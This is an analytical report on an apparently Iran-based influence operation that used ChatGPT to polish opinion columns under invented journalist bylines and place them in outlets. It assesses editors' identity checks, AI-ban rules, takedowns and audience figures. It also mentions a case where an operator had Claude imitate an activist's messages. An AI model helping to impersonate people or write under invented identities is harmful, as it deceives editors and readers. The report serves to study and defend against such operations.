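The Star is the only newspaper known to have printed this column, but others may have too. A search for the title could easily miss them, because newspapers often write their own headlines for columns they receive from outside. Hoskins's unusual name would be a better search term.

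Tom Hastings, PeaceVoice's founding director, said PeaceVoice already had a policy against AI and tightened it after OpenAI contacted him. PeaceVoice also said it had been unaware of the deception, Mina reports. There is no reason to doubt this, since the operation depended on deceiving the people who handled its articles. But it is unclear how closely PeaceVoice had checked Hoskins's identity, since neither account mentions a phone call with him, a request for identification or any other check. PeaceVoice may have checked and been fooled. If it only exchanged emails with him, the operators could have answered its questions with ChatGPT's help.

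There is no public evidence that anyone who handled the column confirmed that Hoskins existed. Adlerstein relied on PeaceVoice to check this, and PeaceVoice may not have done so.

It would also be useful to know when OpenAI contacted Hastings. The Post gives no exact date, but it was before the Post published its story, which was out by 9 October. OpenAI had enough evidence to ban the accounts by August, and the column came out on 22 September. A warning in between could have given PeaceVoice time to withdraw the column. But OpenAI may not have known then that PeaceVoice was involved. The pitch might have been among the emails OpenAI could see, or the operators might have written it somewhere else.

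### Would a stricter AI rule have stopped the column?

PeaceVoice's existing ban apparently did not keep the column out, and a stricter one may not work either. Neither the Post nor Mina gives the wording of the old rule or the new one, so it is unclear what each prohibits. A rule against AI-generated text might not cover a draft that ChatGPT had only revised. A rule against any use of AI would cover that draft, but it would also exclude an honest contributor who had asked a chatbot to correct the grammar.

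Either rule would be hard to enforce. PeaceVoice could ask contributors to declare that they had not used AI, but people who had invented an American journalist would presumably lie. It could also run submissions through detection software, but this is less dependable when a chatbot has only revised a person's draft. The operators could also have reworded a rejected column and sent it again.

Suppose, though, that PeaceVoice could enforce a complete ban on AI without mistakes. The table compares that ban with an equally reliable identity check.

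| Submission | With a complete AI ban | With an identity check |
|---|---|---|
| Real author, no AI | Accepted | Accepted |
| Real author, text polished by AI | Rejected | Accepted |
| Invented author, text polished by AI | Rejected | Rejected |
| Invented author, no AI | Accepted | Rejected |

The ban would have stopped a Hoskins column that ChatGPT had polished, but the operators already had English drafts before they opened ChatGPT and could have submitted the next one without using AI, even if it was less fluent. The ban would also have turned away real writers who had used AI only to improve their prose.

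An AI rule could have been more useful for the portrait than for the text. PeaceVoice or Adlerstein could have run the portrait through OpenAI's verification tool, if it was already available to them, which is much simpler than judging whether a chatbot has edited a paragraph. A generated portrait would not have proved that the author was invented, since a real freelancer may prefer one to a photograph, but it would have been a good reason to ask for a video call. The operators could easily have avoided this check by not sending a portrait, and Middle East Monitor had published Hoskins without one.

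A short video call with each new contributor would have addressed the deception more directly. PeaceVoice was best placed to make it, because one call could have protected every newspaper on its list, while Adlerstein would have had to repeat the work for each unfamiliar author. The operators might have hired an English speaker to play Hoskins, or tried to imitate one with AI, but either would have taken more effort than an email and been more likely to expose them. Among PeaceVoice's changes, the Post and Mina mention only tighter rules on AI, not a check of this kind.

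## What checks did the other outlets make, and how did they respond?

The operators didn't need a distributor like PeaceVoice to publish on Daily Kos or Middle East Monitor. On Daily Kos, they could publish the Hoskins posts themselves. At Middle East Monitor, an editor probably read and accepted each article, and so could have turned the writer away.

### Daily Kos: publishing without an editor

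According to Mina, Daily Kos pointed out that the posts had appeared on its community platform, where no editor had to approve Hoskins. Moderators on such platforms usually look at a post only after somebody complains, and few people have reason to complain about a mild column on the cost of a war.

Many Daily Kos users write under pseudonyms, so an invented name would not have been unusual. The deception was in the biography, because readers could not tell from "Ervin Hoskins, American freelance writer" that the writer was hiding something, the way they could from an obvious username.

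The site's explanation is fair, but it mainly addresses the charge that its editors were careless. It is less relevant to readers, who may have followed a link to a Daily Kos address without noticing which part of the site they were on. Even Mina opens by listing Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor among the "publications" that carried Hoskins, and explains the community platform only much later.

### Middle East Monitor and Geopolitical Monitor: direct submission

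In 2024 Cision's media directory, which publicists use to find outlets, listed Middle East Monitor as accepting unsolicited articles. The operators sent finished drafts with a covering email, so direct submission is the most likely route for most of the 21 articles. The site may have reprinted some of them from elsewhere, since OpenAI's total includes syndicated pieces.

It is less certain how Geopolitical Monitor got its Alice Johnson article. According to Miller, the article was on a different subject from the earlier one at Middle East Monitor, so it was not a reprint. The operators probably emailed it to an editor at Geopolitical Monitor too.

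### What submission rules cover

According to its entry in the Cision directory, Middle East Monitor asks for articles of 800 to 1,200 words on specialised topics related to the Middle East. ChatGPT could easily check a draft against both requirements. The site may have had other rules by 2026, or asked contributors for more than the entry mentions. Hoskins's author page had no portrait, so the site evidently did not require one.

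Geopolitical Monitor's rules from the spring of 2026 are unconfirmed, but five publications on similar subjects show what editors commonly ask for. Fair Observer's *Publish* and Modern Diplomacy's *Contributions Guidelines* are for writers at two sites that take outside submissions. Manara Magazine's *Submission Guidelines* apply to a magazine of the Cambridge Middle East and North Africa Forum, and AL-Monitor's *Submission Guidelines* to a news site about the region. The research organisation MERIP publishes the magazine *Middle East Report*. None of the five is known to have run the operation's articles.

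| Publication | Requirements for the text | Requirements for the author | Could Hoskins have met them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East Monitor (2024) | 800 to 1,200 words on a specialised Middle Eastern topic | Unconfirmed | Yes, for the text |
| Fair Observer | A summary of the piece | A 100-word biography, a photograph and social media links | Yes, with a generated portrait |
| Modern Diplomacy | Original, unpublished work with links to credible sources | A short biography with an institutional affiliation; photograph optional | Only by inventing an affiliation, if the editor insisted on one |
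| MERIP | Work not already published in English, subject to a review for accuracy | A one-sentence description | Yes, for the description |
| AL-Monitor | A specific pitch that refers to primary sources | Unconfirmed | Not with a column based on news reports |
| Manara Magazine | Original work on a current issue in the region | A rule on identity and stated affiliations that applies before acceptance | Probably not, if the editor enforced the rule |

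Fair Observer asks for the most material about the author, but the operators could supply all of it for Hoskins, so it would not have shown an editor whether he existed.

An institutional affiliation is more useful because an editor can call the institution to check it. Hoskins and Feusier had no employer to name, though either could have claimed to be independent. An outlet that refused all independent writers would keep out invented ones like these, but also many real freelancers.

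Modern Diplomacy also checks submissions for plagiarism. This check compares an article with existing texts, so a newly written article would pass under any name.

AL-Monitor defines primary sources as original documents such as official records, interviews and speeches. The thinly sourced Lamington article would have fit that standard poorly. Requiring interviews can also serve as an indirect identity check, because an editor can call the people a reporter interviewed. Opinion columns don't need interviews, which made them convenient for invented journalists.

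AL-Monitor also invites pitches from journalists in Iran, so a writer there could approach at least one international outlet openly. But the operators wanted their criticism of the war to appear to come from Americans, and an Iranian byline would have shown that it didn't.

Manara Magazine comes closest to addressing the problem in this case. Its managing editor both receives pitches and reviews articles, so even a publication with a small newsroom can evidently adopt a rule on identity. The guidelines don't show how often the editor enforces the rule. They are dated 2026, so the magazine may have introduced the rule after OpenAI's disclosure.

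### Does paying contributors help?

To pay a freelancer, a publisher usually needs an account in somebody's name, and American publishers normally also ask for a tax form with a legal name and taxpayer number. Payment can therefore expose an invented writer even when it isn't meant as a check. In 2025, Wired became suspicious of its contributor Margaux Blanchard after she failed to supply the details its payment system required, but it had already published her article.

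Many foreign-policy sites never reach that stage. The *Writer's Guidelines* of Foreign Policy In Focus (FPIF), a nonprofit American site, explain that it lacks the money to pay contributors and offers its platform to experts, advocates and activists "who write as a part of their work or activism". This is sensible for real campaigners, but it also makes a self-described activist like Hoskins look normal if he asks for no money. MERIP pays freelance writers a modest fee at its discretion.

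It is unclear whether Middle East Monitor or Geopolitical Monitor paid any of the personas. If Middle East Monitor paid for any of its 21 articles, its financial records should show where the money went. The account holder's name could reveal more about the operators than all seven biographies, though it might be an intermediary's.

The operators could also have declined a fee, and an editor on a tight budget would probably have welcomed that. A payment system therefore identifies contributors reliably only if the outlet collects the same details from people who decline the money, which amounts to an ordinary identity check that requires more paperwork.

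### How the outlets responded

Middle East Monitor and Daily Kos both said they had removed the articles. Mina, writing on 28 October, reports more generally that outlets took down material or reviewed their procedures.

The exact dates of most of these responses are unclear. One outlet's author pages were already gone when NPR reported on the case, so it either acted within hours of OpenAI's disclosure or had advance warning. OpenAI had contacted PeaceVoice, so it may have contacted others. The Jerusalem Post could still find the Lamington and Gonzalez articles after the disclosure, which suggests that the outlets did not act together.

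Geopolitical Monitor's response is unconfirmed. On 24 November, almost seven weeks after OpenAI's report, the Australian broadcaster ABC published its investigation, which covered the Johnson article in Geopolitical Monitor.

A "review of procedures" could mean a new rule or a brief conversation between two editors. The outlets could make their reviews more useful by publishing the emails the personas sent them, with the dates and any questions the editors asked. Other editors would then know what to look for and could see whether the operators cited earlier bylines when they approached a new outlet.

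The outlets in this case all published the invented journalists, so their checks either failed or did not exist. There is no way to tell from them how many other outlets asked a question that the operators could not answer.

### Should the editors have checked?

The editors have a good defence for accepting each persona's first article. Iran Journal reports that the operators approached small and medium-sized outlets. Editors at such outlets often have little time for each submission, and Fair Observer warns writers that it receives too many queries to answer them all. The articles were mostly opinion, and reporters have not identified false statements about the war that a fact-checker should have caught. Editors who questioned every writer with a short biography and a general interest in world affairs would mostly have questioned real people.

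Mina adds that the use of a community platform or a trusted intermediary is not evidence that editors knowingly took part. This is right, but editors who did not knowingly take part may still have been too trusting.

The defence weakens with each additional article. Middle East Monitor published 21 under at least four names. If there were only four, a 15-minute video call for each would have covered them all in an hour.

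That figure understates the work involved, because Middle East Monitor could not have known which four contributors to call. It would have had to call every new writer it could not otherwise identify. Fair Observer has more than 3,000 authors in over 90 countries. A 15-minute call with each would take about 750 hours, or nearly 19 full working weeks, and arranging calls across that many time zones would add to that. Even spread over many years, this would be a real burden for a small staff.

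An outlet could reduce the work by calling only the contributors it can't identify more easily. A professor who writes from a university address and appears on the university's staff page hardly needs a call. Hoskins and Feusier would still have needed one. The outlet could also wait until a contributor offers a second or third article, which would spare it from calling the many people who write only once, but an invented writer could then get an article published before the outlet called.

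A call shows that somebody will appear and answer to the contributor's name, but it does not prove that the person is American or wrote the article. An editor could still use it to ask Hoskins where he lived and how he came to write about the war. These are ordinary questions for a new contributor, but a stranger reading from a script might struggle to answer them.

Written questions would have been a poor substitute. Mina describes another case from Anthropic's September investigation, in which an operator gave Claude roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate his writing. According to Anthropic, the people who then exchanged messages with the imitation did not know it was one. An invented journalist is easier to play by email than a real activist, because the only earlier writing he could contradict is the operators' own.

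References would have helped only if the referee had met the contributor. If Hoskins had named an editor at Middle East Monitor, that editor could truthfully have confirmed that he sent in articles on time. A former colleague would have been a better referee, but the editor checking the reference would have needed to find the colleague's contact details independently, because the operators could invent a colleague as easily as a journalist.

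The most serious objection to identity checks is that some writers need to hide their identities. AL-Monitor invites journalists from Iran and Syria, among other countries, and some writers there could be in danger if their names became public. An outlet can protect them by learning their real names privately and printing pseudonyms, but it must then keep the real names safe. If someone stole its copies of contributors' passports, the theft could do far more harm than publishing a column by Hoskins. An unrecorded video call is safer because it leaves much less to steal.

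An outlet can reasonably publish a stranger once if his article is good, but by the fifth or sixth article, it is fair to expect that someone there has spoken to him.

### Removing an article or adding a notice

Middle East Monitor and Daily Kos removed the articles, so those pages could no longer deceive readers. The operators also could no longer show the links to another editor or report new views to whoever they answered to.

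But removing an article does not warn people who have already read it. If they return to the page, they will probably see the same error message they would get from any broken link. Middle East Monitor had shared a Johnson article on its Facebook page, Miller reports, and followers who saw it there may never learn that she was invented. Any copies on other sites also stay up without a warning.

Removal could make some of the personas harder to spot. An editor who now searches for Ervin Hoskins will find news reports about the operation, but those reports may be hard to find by searching for a common name such as Alice Johnson. A notice on the persona's old author page would be a much clearer warning.

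Academic journals usually leave a retracted paper online under a prominent notice, so that anyone who follows a reference to it learns what went wrong. An opinion site could do the same. Outsiders could then still check the article's claims and compare it with others from the operation. But people could copy or screenshot the text without the notice, and the outlet would still be hosting an article it published under false pretences.

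An outlet that doesn't want to host the text could replace it with a notice at the same address, giving the article's title, byline and dates, and provide researchers with a copy on request. This seems better than leaving the article untouched or deleting the page, because readers would learn about the deception and the operators would lose their platform. The outlet should post the same notice wherever it promoted the article.

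The notice should also say accurately what was wrong, so it should not use the word "fake". The outlet could say that the author was invented, that OpenAI linked the byline to an operation based in Iran, and that the editors did not know this when they published the piece. It should not blame the Iranian government, because OpenAI did not.

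## What did RFE/RL and ABC Australia find?

Reporters at two broadcasters each took a name from OpenAI's list and looked at what the operators had published under it. RFE/RL profiled Ervin B. Hoskins on 9 October 2026, the day after the disclosure. The ABC, Australia's national public broadcaster, published its report on Alice Johnson on 24 November. All seven names were public by 9 October, when Brodsky listed them, so neither broadcaster had to expose a persona, but each could add detail about what one persona wrote.

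### RFE/RL's profile of Ervin Hoskins

RFE/RL (Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty) is a nonprofit company based in Prague that the US Congress has long funded through the US Agency for Global Media. The profile of a writer who attacked one side in the war therefore came from an organisation funded by that side. RFE/RL is open about its funding, unlike the operators, who hid who they were. However, the CIA secretly funded RFE/RL's two predecessor stations until the early 1970s.

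Bezhan and Langmoen published the profile in English, and other RFE/RL services ran it in their own languages. The Balkan version, *Kako su iranski operativci koristili ChatGPT za objavljivanje lažnih priča u medijima* (Bezhan and Langmoen, 2026), introduces Hoskins as an American freelance journalist who had written dozens of articles against the war for smaller American outlets in recent months. According to this version, the articles portrayed the United States as the aggressor, Israel as an unreliable ally and Iran as a defiant underdog.

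At Middle East Monitor, the operators described him as a freelance writer and an activist, a more modest title than "journalist". Readers of that biography could at least expect him to argue a position, while readers who took him for a journalist might have assumed that he had done some reporting. His known articles show little sign of any.

If "dozens" means at least 24 articles, Hoskins accounted for about a quarter or more of the operation's output. An equal split among seven personas would have given him about 14, so the operators apparently favoured him. At most 18 of Middle East Monitor's 21 known articles were his, because at least three belonged to other personas. At least six Hoskins articles must therefore have appeared elsewhere, and only a few of those have been found, on Daily Kos and in the Port St. Joe Star.

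RFE/RL's description of the outlets fits the Star, but not Middle East Monitor, which is in London, or Daily Kos, which the Washington Post counts among the large publications that carried him. Other local papers that took PeaceVoice's columns could therefore account for the rest. RFE/RL could test this guess by publishing the list of articles behind its figure.

RFE/RL's description of what Hoskins argued is harder to accept. According to i24NEWS, OpenAI used almost the same three points, in the same order, to describe the operation's social media comments. The operators may have put the same messages in the articles and the comments, or RFE/RL may have applied OpenAI's summary of the comments to the articles.

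Hoskins's April and September articles make the second explanation plausible, because both were about what the war costs Americans. Middle East Monitor illustrated the April article with a photograph whose file name refers to average US petrol prices passing $4 a gallon for the first time since 2022. But some of the articles may still have been online when Bezhan and Langmoen were writing, so they could have read harsher ones that the outlets have since removed.

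### The evidence that Hoskins was invented

RFE/RL published about a day after OpenAI, so its reporters had little time to establish independently that Hoskins did not exist. The best public evidence of this is OpenAI's link between the name and its banned accounts, Instagram's location label and the Washington Post's test of the portrait.

OpenAI made the accusation and also built the tool used in the portrait test, so the test is less independent than it looks. But anyone can repeat the test, and OpenAI would take a large risk by rigging a public tool to support one report.

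The lack of any offline trace of Hoskins would be further evidence that he was invented. A real American freelancer usually has former colleagues, an old address or school records, and has every reason to object publicly when a large company announces that he is fictional. Nobody is known to have come forward as Ervin Hoskins. That silence is harder to explain for someone who supposedly had accounts on four social networks and strong opinions about the news than it would be for a retired writer with no internet connection.

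The fullest explanations from people who handled his work are the ones that the Star's publisher and PeaceVoice's director gave the Washington Post.

### Earlier invented journalists

An article from RFE/RL's Russian service, which InternetUA republished in Ukrainian on 18 October, compares the seven personas with Alice Donovan, a fake journalist. Russian military intelligence invented her and used the persona to place articles in Western publications in 2016 and 2017.

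In the article's other example, people linked to Russia's former "troll factory" ran a sham news site called PeaceData in 2020 and recruited real journalists who did not know whom they were writing for. Bogus Bylines instead offered invented journalists to real publications. Editors can guard against an invented contributor like Hoskins by checking who their contributors are, but a freelancer approached by a site like PeaceData has to check the editor.

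This history is the most helpful addition RFE/RL's coverage makes to the basic facts of the case. It shows that people were planting invented columnists before ChatGPT existed, which a reader could otherwise easily miss.

### How RFE/RL's wording changed between languages

RFE/RL was less careful about who ran the operation. Its English headline refers to "Iranian operatives", and the Ukrainian headline at Radio Svoboda calls them Iranian agents. The Russian-service article, in InternetUA's Ukrainian text, goes further and states that Iran's intelligence services used the seven names.

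OpenAI did not find that. The campaign looked like it was for hire, and Iran's intelligence services may have been the client, but the article gives no evidence for this where it makes the claim. The comparison with Donovan may have led to the mistake, because both operations used the same trick and a state agency did run her.

### ABC's investigation of Alice Johnson

Cedar News' *Iran-based operation used ChatGPT to create fake news, influence Australians* (2026) reproduces what appear to be the ABC's headline and opening sentence. That opening sentence describes a fake journalist who wrote articles and posts on X "about Australia's involvement in the US-Iran War". Miller summarizes the investigation much more fully for Iran News Update.

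Miller's account calls for caution because the site files the story under "Terrorism" and attributes the operation to "the regime's influence networks", which again goes further than OpenAI did. The dates, outlets and number of posts are more dependable, because the ABC's reporters could look them up and a reader could compare them with the ABC's story. Cedar News confirms only the outline.

According to Miller, the ABC identified at least two Johnson articles and several posts specifically about Australian politics. The ABC was looking for local material in a network that OpenAI had already exposed. This made sense for an Australian broadcaster, since OpenAI's staff had about 100 articles to deal with and no special reason to follow Australian fuel policy.

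### The article about warships

Johnson's first known article about Australia appeared in Middle East Monitor in March 2026. It concerned the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage out of the Persian Gulf that normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Australia had no immediate plan to send warships there, and Johnson presented this as evidence that Washington and its allies were divided.

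The premise of Johnson's article was true and easy to find. Bernama's *Australia Will Not Send Naval Forces To Strait Of Hormuz* (2026) reports that on 16 March Catherine King, the Australian transport minister, ruled out sending a ship after Trump had called on allies to help secure the strait. King was speaking on ABC Radio National, which is part of the broadcaster that later investigated Johnson.

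Johnson's interpretation was arguable. Trump's open dissatisfaction supported it. The Nightly's *Australia joins UK, Japan pledging ‘appropriate efforts’ in Strait of Hormuz* quotes him as being "very surprised" that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had not sent troops to the Middle East. Miller's subheading about "manufactured divisions" is misleading because the operators did not have to manufacture a disagreement that Trump was describing on television.

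But the same reporting shows a narrower split than a refusal to help. King said she was not aware of any American request for a ship, and Australia had provided aircraft to help defend the United Arab Emirates. According to The Nightly's headline, about a week after King's interview, Australia joined Britain and Japan in a pledge to make "appropriate efforts" in the strait. A fair article on allied divisions would have mentioned the aircraft. It could have mentioned the pledge only if it was published late enough in the month, and Miller does not give the exact date.

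### The article about fuel tax

Geopolitical Monitor published the second article about a month later. In it, Johnson used Australia's fuel tax cut to argue that the war was forcing Western countries to absorb its economic costs.

This inference is reasonable as far as it goes. When oil prices rise, a government can lower the price drivers pay at the pump by cutting fuel tax, but it then has to borrow, spend less or raise other taxes to make up for the lost revenue, which moves the cost from drivers to taxpayers. Australia did this in 2022, when it halved fuel tax for six months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up oil prices.

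A tax cut is also weak evidence about who is to blame for a war. Few people would have used the 2022 cut to argue that Ukraine's supporters should stop resisting Russia. Johnson's readers needed to know more than the war's cost to conclude that America was at fault. In particular, they needed to know what part Iran had played in making the strait dangerous. Miller's summary does not mention whether Johnson discussed this. An author writing from Iran had an obvious reason to leave it out, but readers could not take that into account because they did not know where she was.

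On this evidence, neither article was "fake news", the phrase the ABC used in its headline. The ABC's opening sentence is more accurate because it calls the journalist fake.

### Johnson's posts on X

Johnson's X account had more than 100 posts, and X has since suspended it. Several posts were about Australian politics. Some included videos of protests in Sydney against a visit by Israel's president, Isaac Herzog. Others featured Grace Tame criticising Israel. Tame, a campaigner for survivors of child sexual abuse, was Australian of the Year in 2021.

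The protesters and Tame are real people who were expressing their own views. An influence operation can share anyone's video without permission, so its choice of Tame isn't evidence that she knew about Johnson or had any connection with Iran. News coverage that mentions her next to the word "Iran-based" could easily leave the wrong impression.

Herzog visited in February 2026, and the war began on 28 February. If Johnson posted the videos at the time of the visit, the operators were interested in Australian arguments about Israel before the war gave them a reason to write about Australian warships. They may instead have posted the footage later. The dates of the posts would show when the videos appeared, but outsiders can't easily check them since the suspension.

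The account was not very active. Its 100 posts would average about seven a month if the operators ran it for all 15 months of the operation, but they may have opened it much later and posted more often. Either way, it could have served mainly to reassure an editor who searched for her, and reposting a protest video took far less work than writing an article.

### Were Australians the target?

The sources make three different claims. The ABC says in its opening sentence that Johnson wrote about Australia, and adds in its headline that there was an attempt to influence Australians. Miller writes that the operation "specifically targeted Australian public opinion". The evidence for Johnson's interest in Australia is good, but the evidence that the operators were trying to reach Australians is weaker, because people often write about a country for foreign readers.

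| Evidence | Why it suggests Australian readers | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The warship article | It criticised a current Australian policy debate's implications for the alliance | Australia was a convenient example of an American ally keeping its distance |
| The fuel tax article | Australian motorists had a direct interest in the subject | It was one more example of the war's cost to the West |
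| Videos of the Sydney protests | They showed a local dispute | Critics of Israel in many countries share such videos |
| Posts featuring Grace Tame | Few people outside Australia know who she is | The operators may have reposted whatever was already popular |

The Tame posts are the best evidence for targeting. Most American readers would not know who she is, so whoever posted about her probably expected Australians to see it. The articles are weaker evidence. Hoskins wrote about Hormuz and American household costs in Middle East Monitor on 29 April, around when Johnson wrote about Australian fuel tax in Geopolitical Monitor. The two personas seem to have made the same argument, that the war was raising costs for ordinary people in the West, with examples from different countries.

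The choice of outlets also suggests that the campaign was not aimed mainly at Australia. None of the nine outlets known to have published the operation's articles is Australian, though the full list is not public and may include one that is. Middle East Monitor, for example, is British, and Geopolitical Monitor is Canadian. Australia has its own opinion sites that accept outside contributors, and the operation's team, which compared its drafts with submission guidelines, could have found them.

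The personas do not appear to have been designed for the region either. None is known to have claimed to be Australian. The closest was Noah Lamington, a supposed New Zealander who shares his surname with a popular Australian cake. If the operators had a plan for the region, he was the natural choice to write about it, but his known article is about the Israeli parliament, and they used the Alice Johnson persona to write about Australia.

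Two articles out of almost 100 is also a small share, though the ABC may have missed some. A network that writes about an American-led war for over a year will probably mention most of America's allies, so an Australian reporter who searches its articles for Australia is likely to find something. A Canadian or German reporter searching for their own country might too. Counting how often the personas wrote about each country would show whether Australia received unusual attention, but Miller doesn't mention the ABC making such a comparison.

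OpenAI could settle much of this from its records. The operators typed their instructions into ChatGPT, so a request to make a draft appeal to Australian readers would be strong evidence of targeting. So would English comments under posts by Australian politicians or newspapers. Traffic to the two sites can't settle it, because the number of Australian visitors doesn't show whom the operators were trying to reach.

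The evidence so far suggests that the operators used Australian material and probably hoped that some Australians would see the posts. It does not support the claim that they ran a dedicated campaign to change Australian opinion.

OpenAI's earlier disclosure makes little difference to that conclusion. The ABC's findings were still true, though less urgent. By 24 November, OpenAI had banned the accounts, Middle East Monitor said it had removed the articles, and the name Alice Johnson had been public for more than six weeks. The ABC was telling Australians about an attempt that had already been exposed, but many of them would not otherwise have connected it with their own country.

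### The Australian government's response

Miller reports that Penny Wong, the foreign minister, "was expected to address the operation in federal parliament" on 25 November, as an example of how foreign actors exploit AI. Whether she did is unconfirmed. Miller's article is dated 26 November but still describes the speech as expected, which suggests that the line came from an earlier story. Hansard, the official record of parliament, would show whether Wong raised the case and whether she blamed the Iranian government for it.

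The ABC could hardly have known what Wong planned to say unless she or her office had told someone. If so, the government had decided to use the case before most Australians had heard of it, perhaps to support a wider argument about foreign interference. This would help explain why a network that OpenAI had exposed in October became Australian news in late November, though it would not make the ABC's findings wrong.

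Wong had strong reasons to take an Iranian connection seriously. In August 2025 Australia expelled Iran's ambassador after ASIO, its domestic intelligence agency, concluded that Iran had directed at least two antisemitic arson attacks, one in Sydney and one in Melbourne. That history makes Australia a more plausible target for a covert campaign, but it doesn't show that the Iranian government was behind the invented journalists. The evidence in the two cases is very different. ASIO accused the Iranian state of directing the arson, while OpenAI found an unidentified group that was probably working for hire.

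The distinction could matter in court as well as in parliament. Australia's foreign interference offences cover covert or deceptive attempts to influence its politics by people acting for a "foreign principal", which broadly means a foreign government, a body it controls or a foreign political organisation. A prosecutor would have to show who the operators were working for.

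## How many people did the articles reach?

The published figures describe the audience of one outlet and the response to the operation's social media comments. They do not show how many people read the articles. Coverage of the case tends to merge four quantities:

| Quantity | What it counts | Evidence for Bogus Bylines |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet's audience | People who visit or follow the outlet for any reason | Follower counts and a traffic estimate for Middle East Monitor |
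| Article's readers | People who opened and read one article | No figure in the main press accounts |
| Engagement | Likes, shares and comments | Low for the operation's own comments; no totals for the articles in the main press accounts |
| Changed opinions | Readers who think differently afterwards | No measurement in the main press accounts |

An outlet's audience is usually far larger than the readership of any one article, and most readers never click "like". Engagement is also a poor measure of persuasion, because people often share what they already believe, and an article can change someone's mind even if they never respond to it online.

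### OpenAI's rating

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six levels describing how far material has spread from where it started. Ben Nimmo devised the scale in 2020 for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and later joined OpenAI as an investigator.

| Level | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms |
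| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Beyond social media, into the mainstream press or broadcasting |
| 5 | Amplification by a celebrity or similarly prominent person |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, such as violence |

OpenAI rated the articles level 4 and the comments level 2, according to Iran Journal. The Jerusalem Post explains that the articles rated higher because the operators got material into mainstream outlets.

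Level 4 is high compared with OpenAI's earlier cases. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none of the five operations OpenAI disclosed in May 2024 scored above 2. According to NPR, however, part of the Russian operation reached more widely than Bogus Bylines or anything else in OpenAI's October report. Its operators tricked Peruvian schools into holding activities about a Ukrainian nationalist, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on the nationalist's admirers.

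The scale does not measure how many people read an article. A column in a Florida weekly and an article on a site with two million followers both take an operation beyond social media, although their potential readerships are very different.

The scale also does not suit this operation well. It was built with social media operations in mind, where a journalist typically picks up a story after it has attracted some notice. These operators went straight to editors, so a single acceptance could bring them to level 4 before anybody had read the article.

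Calling these outlets "mainstream" is also debatable, since i24NEWS, relaying the Washington Post, describes them as largely outside the mainstream media. The rating is easier to defend if level 4 means any established publication with its own readers, though the unedited Daily Kos posts hardly qualify even then.

### The comment campaign

Iran Journal reports that the operation's accounts posted comments in Persian and English, often only minutes apart. Most of the material was about the war, and a smaller share of the comments dealt with American domestic politics. Some comments promoted articles that the operators had placed, so any count of how often people shared those articles would have to exclude the operators' own shares.

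The comments attracted little attention. Most got only a few likes, and many of those came from the operation's own accounts, so the public response was even smaller than the totals suggest.

An operation can be rated level 2 with little success. OpenAI gave a low level 2 to an earlier Iranian operation because it was active on several platforms, although OpenAI found no evidence that real people had picked up or widely shared its content. In January 2025, one of that operation's X accounts had 157 followers and was following 895 accounts.

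Many people may have seen the comments even though few liked them, since readers can see a reply under a popular post without reacting to it. The view counts in the operators' internal reports relied on this uncertainty, but most people who viewed a post probably never scrolled down to the replies.

Likes are a particularly poor measure of how well the hostile replies to Iran International worked. The operators may have wanted to wear down its staff or make the channel look unpopular, and the replies could do either without getting likes. At least one of the articles also targeted the channel. In it, "Sofia Gonzalez" (i24NEWS's spelling) accused Iran International of helping to create the impression that Iranians welcomed the attacks on their country.

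### Did the articles reach more people than the comments?

NPR reports that OpenAI examined the Russian and Iranian campaigns and found that those aimed at established media "appeared to have reached a wider audience" than those using fake social media accounts. Miller describes the advantage more cautiously as a wider potential reach.

The caution is justified because OpenAI could see how many likes the comments received, while the published evidence for the articles is mostly the size of the outlets' audiences, which shows only how many people could have seen them.

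For Middle East Monitor, though, OpenAI's conclusion is very likely correct. In another earlier Iranian operation, which OpenAI placed at level 1, typical posts on X had 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. If Middle East Monitor shared an article on Facebook and only one in 5,000 of its followers saw it, about 400 people would have seen it. The comparison is much less certain for a small foreign-policy site that did not promote the article.

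The operators of Bogus Bylines also did not have to build an audience, because the outlets already had one. Earlier campaigns had trouble reaching people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* describes a network that used ChatGPT to write for its own websites and social media accounts. OpenAI found no indication that anyone was sharing the web articles on social media. In May 2024, Michigan Public (2024) had quoted Nimmo as saying that an operation would struggle without "the distribution systems to land it in front of people" in a credible way.

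### What the Australian figures can show

Miller's account of the ABC investigation gives two audience figures when discussing Alice Johnson's March 2026 article about Australian warships. Miller writes that "the publication" had approximately 22,000 visits from Australia during October, and that Middle East Monitor shared the article on a Facebook page with more than two million followers. Both figures describe an outlet's audience, which is easily mistaken for the number of people who read the article.

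"The publication" evidently means Middle East Monitor, not the article. The 22,000 is an estimate by Semrush, a marketing company that models websites' traffic. It covers the whole site and counts visits, not people, so someone who visited every day in October would be counted 31 times.

October is also the wrong month for estimating how many people read the article. It was seven months after publication, when few people would normally be reading about a debate from March. The article was probably offline for most of the month, because the site apparently removed the personas' work around the time of OpenAI's disclosure. Some of October's visitors may have come because they had read about the fake journalists.

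If the site had the same number of Australian visits in March, at most 22,000 visits could have included the Johnson article, or fewer than one for every thousand Australians. The actual number was probably far lower, because visitors had many other articles to choose from. For example, if the site published 500 articles that month and each visit included two of them, the average article would have had about 88 views from Australia. The 500 and the two are invented, and readership is uneven, so the Johnson article could have done much better or worse than the average.

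Even the upper limit on readership is uncertain, because March was the first full month of the war and a site about the Middle East may have been much busier then than in October.

The Facebook page's two million followers live all over the world, and Miller doesn't say what share are in Australia. Facebook also shows a typical post to only a small fraction of a page's followers, and most people who see a link don't click on it. If, for illustration, 2% of the followers saw the post and 1% of those clicked, the article would have gained about 400 readers worldwide. The number of followers isn't a strict maximum, though, because people can share a post with friends who don't follow the page.

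The Jerusalem Post gives the follower counts of one unnamed outlet in August 2026: nearly two million on Facebook, about 355,000 on X and more than 544,000 on Instagram. The outlet is almost certainly Middle East Monitor, since i24NEWS reports the same Facebook figure for it. The three counts total about 2.9 million, but someone who follows the outlet on all three platforms would be counted three times. The Jerusalem Post's subheading says that outlets shared the articles "to millions of social media followers". That is true of the pages' combined followings, but it is easy to misread as the number of people who saw the articles.

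### Evidence about individual articles

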